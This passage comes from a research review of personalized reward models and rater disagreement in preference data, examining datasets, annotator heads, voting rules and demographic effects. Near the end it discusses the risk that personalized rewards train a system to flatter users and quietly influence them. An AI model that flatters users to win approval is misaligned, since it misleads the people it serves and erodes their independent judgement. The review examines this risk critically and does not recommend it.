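On PRISM, with about 15 comparisons per person, personal tastes could be half as strong as shared ones and still yield almost no gain in accuracy. The null result on Community Alignment is more informative. The data are consistent with a gain of at most about half a point, which is evidence against tastes half as strong as the shared ones, at least among tastes that the embedding represents. Tastes a quarter as strong would be undetectable, even though they would reverse the shared ranking on one pair in twelve. The true limit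 on the gain is probably higher than half a point, because choosing one answer from a set yields several comparisons that are not independent.

Other information about a person may help more than extra comparisons, each of which conveys at most one bit. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) trained a small network to choose among candidate answers using a summary of the user's history, and scored the candidates by their overlap with text the user had written. Although it had no personal heads, the network beat much larger general reward models on all nine datasets. But part of this success may come from matching the topics a person writes about rather than the qualities they prefer.

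The frozen embedding is a more serious concern for the Community Alignment result. Skywork was trained on pooled comparisons, and in the simulation by Barreto and colleagues, a new head on a pooled trunk gained almost nothing. *Reward Basis Decomposition* keeps the raters separate when learning V, but V can only draw on what Skywork already represents. The result therefore applies to personal weights on a pooled trunk, not to the full design, in which the raters' disagreements shape the trunk.

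Studies that did adjust the trunk have not found large gains either. The variational method retrained its whole language model and reached only 61.8% on PRISM. A version with 8 billion parameters scored less than a point higher than one with 0.6 billion. But PRISM has too few comparisons per person to settle whether adjusting the trunk helps. The most useful next experiment would train the trunk with separate heads on the Community Alignment raters who made hundreds of comparisons, then compare the result with a pooled reward whose trunk was tuned equally well.

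Answers that are too alike could also hide differences between people. This is less plausible for Community Alignment, which was designed to have varied answers. In PRISM, the answers may instead differ too much, because 21 models of varying ability wrote them. Pairing the best-scored answer with the worst then selects pairs that differ in general quality, and people with quite different tastes will agree on which answer is better.

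The remaining explanation is that people mostly want the same things from these answers. *Reward Basis Decomposition* split 941 Community Alignment raters into two random halves and found that weights learned from one half predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own weights did (67.0% against 67.2%). Two random halves would have similar averages even if individuals differed widely, so this result shows only that the average is stable. Stronger evidence for shared preferences is that a rater's own weights did no better than a stranger's.

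Even the shared preferences seem partly specific to each dataset. Population weights learned on PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, below Skywork's 63.6% on the same test. The weights that raters share also fail to predict about a third of the choices in Community Alignment. Careless answers, tastes that change from one question to the next, and stable tastes that the trunk doesn't represent would all produce this result.

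## Data from real raters: what disagreement consists of and how to treat it

Shared preferences do not predict a third of the choices in Community Alignment. Whether any method can predict them depends on why the raters disagree. One person may pick answer B because she misread answer A, and another because she thinks A is wrong, but the dataset records the same vote for both.

### Slips, unclear questions, tastes and values

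A slip is a choice the rater would take back on a second look. An unclear question leads raters to judge different things, as when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Differences of taste concern what suits the rater, such as a short answer or a friendly tone, and she doesn't mind if other people get something else. Differences of value concern what the system should do for anyone, such as whether it should help with a request that might hurt somebody.

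*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences in how annotators label the same data. Several labels may be reasonable, whereas the word "disagreement" suggests that at most one is right. Three tests help to distinguish the sources of disagreement.

| Source | Same person asked again | Agreement within groups | Stated reasons | Consequence for a shared objective |
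|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Answer often changes | No pattern | Missing, or don't fit the choice | Collect more answers and average them |
| Unclear question | Stable if the rater keeps to one reading | High among people with the same reading | Address different questions | Rewrite the question |
| Taste | Mostly stable | May or may not follow background | Concern what suits the rater | Personalize, or accept a compromise |
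| Value | Mostly stable | Higher where background shapes the value | Concern what is right or harms others | Somebody has to choose a rule |

### Asking the same person twice

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer drew on memories of the user and the other did not. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% when their original preference was strong and 59% when it was slight.

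Raters' inconsistency limits how well any model could predict their choices. Suppose a rater picks her usual answer with probability p on every pair. If p is 0.8, two independent choices on the same pair match with probability p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68, and even a perfect model of her would be right only 80% of the time. If she is instead certain about some pairs and guesses on the others, the same 68% match rate limits the model's accuracy to 68%. The 67% accuracy on Community Alignment may therefore be closer to the maximum than it looks, although the task was different and ten people are a small sample.

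Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether raters have stable preferences before deciding how to combine or personalize them. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. These people had no opinion but answered anyway. Others form a preference on the spot, so the wording or order of the options can change it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning. They worry that training treats this person's answers the same as those of people who have no opinion or are swayed by wording.

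An analysis of PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, shows that inconsistent raters can change results. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters at random would also reverse some close votes, so inconsistency may not account for all of the 18.6%. Repeat labelling also can't detect an unclear question if each rater keeps to one reading of it. For example, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly reliable.

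### Whether groups agree among themselves

If background explains a disagreement, people from the same background should agree with each other more than with outsiders. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers on five qualities. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

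But raters within each group also disagreed a lot with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters. A separate reward model for each demographic group would therefore still average over much disagreement.

Ali and colleagues also report that raters differed on 85% of the answers, which they take as evidence of conflicting preferences. Small rating errors could produce nearly the same figure. Suppose three people share one opinion on a five-point scale. Each gives the true rating half the time, and otherwise is equally likely to rate one step above or below it. At least two of their ratings will differ 84% of the time.

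Demographic groups may also be the wrong ones to compare. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) studies experts who rated mental-health answers, and attributes their disagreement to their professional frameworks, not their demographics. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how often they agree instead of by demographics. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses a statistical model to separate item difficulty, stable differences between annotators, and the tendency of particular pairs to agree or clash. In its case study, difficulty alone did not explain most of the disagreement, which followed stable patterns between people.

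Even a stable pattern in a rater's labels may not reflect the rater's values. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examines four annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another. One chose "neutral" most often, and another chose "contradiction". They may simply have different habits in using the labels.

### What people say they want

People's stated reasons can reveal differences that don't show up in their choices. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed the instructions that PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote for an ideal AI system. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value exceeded 23%. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted claims backed by expert sources, some wanted to hear all sides, and some wanted unpopular views they thought others were suppressing.

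Other requests conflicted directly. The researchers counted 131 people who wanted the AI to seem human and 76 who did not. Safety guardrails had 106 supporters and 38 opponents. Many participants also attached conditions, such as wanting the AI to sound human only if asked.

PRISM's participants do disagree about values, even though personal heads have not predicted their choices better than a pooled reward. This may be partly because someone who dislikes humanlike chatbots can't show it by choosing between two equally humanlike replies. The written answers are also limited, because participants wrote only a few sentences about whatever came to mind, and two researchers who coded a sample of them agreed only moderately.

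Reasons are also useful for checking labels. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) finds that annotators who give the same type of reason usually choose the same label. But *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) concludes that explanations don't fully settle whether an unusual label reflects a real difference or carelessness, since people can explain a careless choice afterwards.

### Why people disagree about chatbot answers

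In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several annotators judged the same pairs of answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which had four annotators per pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which had three to five. Both figures leave out pairs on which no annotator had more than a slight preference.

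Slips alone could produce a rate like 39%. If four annotators share a preference and each slips 12% of the time, they will split on 40% of pairs. Slips are a less likely explanation for the 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs on which annotators strongly preferred opposite answers.

The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and recorded likely causes. A pair could have several. These are some of the main ones:

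| Likely cause | Closest source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | Unclear question | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | Taste | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | Taste | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Taste | 14% | 22% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | Value | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | Value or taste | 20% | 0% |
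| Errors in an answer | Slip, or different weight on the error | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes. But they inferred the causes from the answers, without asking the annotators. Two answers nearly always differ in length, so a difference in length doesn't prove that length divided the annotators. The table is therefore better evidence of possible causes of disagreement than of actual ones. Even so, it suggests that annotators disagreed far more over style than over whether to refuse a request.

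Ordinary reward models don't detect these divisions well. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, put the two answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed and 1.34 points apart when they strongly disagreed. Zhang and colleagues also trained models that predict a spread of rewards for each answer. They measured how often a model ranks a pair that divides annotators as more divisive than a pair they agree on. Guessing would score 0.5, and ordinary models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The models that predict a spread scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 without losing accuracy, so developers can use them to find some divisive pairs but will miss many.

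### Classifiers with a head for each annotator

Researchers gave each annotator a separate head in text classifiers before they did the same for raters in reward models. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) used BERT, an early language model, as the shared trunk. Its main dataset has 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators labelled as hate speech or not. They labelled an average of about 4,800 posts each, far more than the 15 or so comparisons each PRISM participant made.

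The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged posts that are hateful (precision) with the share of hateful posts that the model flags (recall). The models with heads predicted the majority label by a vote among the heads.

| Training method | F1 on majority labels | F1 on each annotator's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on majority labels | 57.3 | not reported |
| A separate model for each annotator | 53.5 | 60.9 |
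| A shared trunk with a head for each annotator | 59.5 | 63.2 |

The shared trunk clearly beat separate models, and training took 22 minutes instead of 158. It is less clear whether the heads learned personal views. Davani and colleagues did not test how well the majority-trained model predicts each annotator's own labels, the comparison that matters most for personalization. The majority-trained model also flagged more posts, with 69% recall and 50% precision, compared with about 60% and 59% for the heads. A stricter threshold for the majority-trained model might therefore have closed part of the gap in F1.

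The results were weaker on Reddit posts that 82 annotators had labelled for six emotions, where the majority-trained model did better on four. When Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the heads did better on four emotions, although the ranges of scores largely overlapped. Some heads had no positive examples of an emotion in their training data.

The spread between heads is a useful measure of uncertainty. If a share q of the heads call a post hateful, the variance of their votes is q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when they split evenly. The variance averaged 0.049 on posts where the combined prediction was right and 0.170 where it was wrong. It also tracked real disagreement better than two standard measures of a single model's uncertainty, so a platform could use it to send contested posts to human moderators. However, a model with one output, trained to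 predict disagreement directly, did about as well, so a platform that only wants to know which posts divide people may not need the heads.

Per-annotator classifiers may also have an advantage over reward models trained on comparisons. People differ consistently in how readily they call something hateful, and each annotator's head can capture this by adding a constant to its score. This doesn't help a reward model trained on comparisons, because the constant is added to both responses' scores and cancels out.

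### The line between hateful and offensive

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts that three annotators each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed on about half the posts. In the test set, 43% of the divided posts were split only between "hateful" and "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues argue that people draw the line between the two in different places, and that taking a majority vote treats one side's line as fact.

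Their best evidence comes from the words that annotators highlighted to justify their labels. When two annotators chose different labels at this boundary, they had usually highlighted overlapping words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones. Misreading therefore probably doesn't explain many of the splits. The highlights don't show that each person draws the line in the same place every time, because nobody labelled the same post twice.

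Three BERT models did much worse on divided posts.

| Training method | Accuracy where annotators agreed | Accuracy where they disagreed | Average confidence when wrong at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| Share of annotators who chose each label | 80.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
| A head for each of 106 annotators, then averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% |

This result is weaker evidence against personal heads than it seems, because Muhumuza and colleagues averaged the heads and scored the result against the majority label. They did not test whether each head predicted its own annotator, and they acknowledge that averaging can hide minority views. The heads did improve calibration, since the model was much less confident when it was wrong.

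Having only three annotators per post is a more basic limit. A two-to-one split may mean that a third of people hold the minority view, or that one person made a mistake. The majority label is also unreliable. If 60% of all annotators would call a post hateful and the rest would call it offensive, a majority of three random annotators will choose "offensive" 35% of the time. Low accuracy on divided posts is therefore partly due to which annotators happened to label them, and no training method can remove that.

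### When several answers are acceptable

People who prefer one answer may still find the other acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians judge whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable, instead of choosing the best. Three people judged the answers to each of the 107 prompts. A question about the year of Malaysia's independence, for example, may have more than one valid answer, because Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia formed in 1963.

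On 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three judges. Training on a single winner would discard the other acceptable answers. Chua and colleagues argue that a more diverse group of raters would not fix this, because the loss happens when developers reduce the judgements to one winner.

The 79% figure doesn't by itself show that the judges had any shared view of the answers. They accepted 65% of all the answers they rated, and if they had done so independently and at random, about 80% of prompts would have met the same condition. Their written reasons are better evidence. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for instance, judges accepted one answer as practical advice and another for balancing moral principle against career obligations.

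The finding also allows a more optimistic reading than the one Chua and colleagues give. If people who prefer different answers would accept either, a shared system can serve both reasonably well. A forced choice hides this because it records a mild preference and a firm objection the same way. If raters also marked the answers they found unacceptable, developers could see where a compromise exists.

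### How raters and voting rules change the trained model

Ali and colleagues also tested whether these choices affect a finished chatbot. They trained seven language models on ratings from different groups and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' answers. Toxicity scores were 0.035 lower after training on women's ratings than on men's. Emotional-awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White raters' feedback than on Black raters'.

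The treatment of disagreement had a larger effect on toxicity.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each answer | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

In the study by Ali and colleagues, averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though averaging removes the disagreement. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from using every rater's information, which a majority vote partly discards, rather than from preserving disagreement, which they conclude makes models safer. The method that required full agreement also had far less data, since raters agreed fully on only about 15% of answers.

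The scores also can't show which model served each group best. GPT-4o-mini judged every answer by one standard, and people who disagree about what is toxic may also disagree with that standard. A test of representation would have the groups themselves compare the models.

### Personalize, choose a rule openly, or offer several answers

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that a pooled reward serves an average user who may not exist. A person whose preferences on length, tone and technical detail are all in the minority gets an answer that matches none of them. Giving that person a different answer does not harm the majority. This argument is strongest for differences of taste, which seem to be common in the pairs that Zhang and colleagues studied. Gârbacea responds to the objection that preferences are unstable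 by arguing that some, such as communication style, are fairly stable, and that a good system would treat these differently from preferences that change with the situation.

Finding out what suits each person is difficult in practice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the answer that used their memories 39% of the time and the one that didn't 42% of the time, and the rest were ties. When the researchers told the chatbot to use personal information wherever possible, the figures were 35% and 49%. People can want different answers from one another and still dislike a system's attempt to personalize them.

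Training applies a voting rule even if nobody chooses one, so there is a case for choosing it openly. Halpern and colleagues explain that a seemingly technical step can change which rule is applied. If developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, the reward ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, instead of by Borda count. Choosing the rule openly lets people see who loses from it and argue for another, but it doesn't make the losers better off or correct votes cast by mistake or by raters who were answering different questions.

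A system could also present several answers or ask what the user meant. This suits unclear questions best, because a short clarification may remove the disagreement. Current tests can discourage asking for clarification. In WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model scores chatbot answers, Zhang and colleagues examined six ambiguous prompts where one chatbot had asked for clarification. That chatbot lost in five of them. Developers could also offer several models with different values, but agreement within Ali and colleagues' demographic groups was low, which suggests that a model for each group would suit many members poorly.

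### Flattery, third parties and missing groups

If a person prefers answers that agree with her, a personal head will score agreement highly, and the better it fits her choices, the more the system will flatter her. Gârbacea also warns of filter bubbles, in which people see only views like their own, and of systems that make current values so comfortable that people stop reconsidering them. She proposes personalizing within limits and continuing to expose users to other views. She adds that a uniform system carries the opposite risk, and cites research in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions.

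Users have mixed views on personalization. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's analysis, 12% of participants asked for some form of customization and about 1% explicitly rejected personalization. But 18% said that an AI should not be biased or try to influence its users, and a system that flatters people may influence them without their noticing.

Some choices affect people other than the user. Gârbacea, a strong advocate of personalization, would personalize style, tone and length but require safeguards for sensitive topics and keep one standard for factual accuracy and for content that could harm others. This narrows the dispute considerably, but somebody still has to decide where the boundary lies, and people disagree about that. Half of PRISM's participants asked for truthfulness, for example, but they would not all accept the same standard of accuracy. Offering several answers doesn't help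 when only one action is possible, as when a robot in a shared kitchen must carry a mug either high or low.

None of these approaches helps people whose judgements the developers never collected. A personal head can't express a concern that the trunk omits, a voting rule can't count absent voters, and a set of answers to choose from may not include one that suits them. Ali and colleagues' sample covers two countries and has too few conservatives, older adults and gender minorities. PRISM is more international, but all its participants are English-speaking online workers. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, finds that majority votes typically default to a Western, White and male perspective.

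Adding a few people from a missing group is not enough if a majority vote then overrules them. When a group makes up 10% of the raters and three random raters judge each answer, its members will form the majority less than 3% of the time. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend that members of targeted communities help label hateful posts. They also call for fair pay, clear warnings, mental-health support and a free choice about whether to take part, because the work repeatedly exposes these raters to abuse of their own community.
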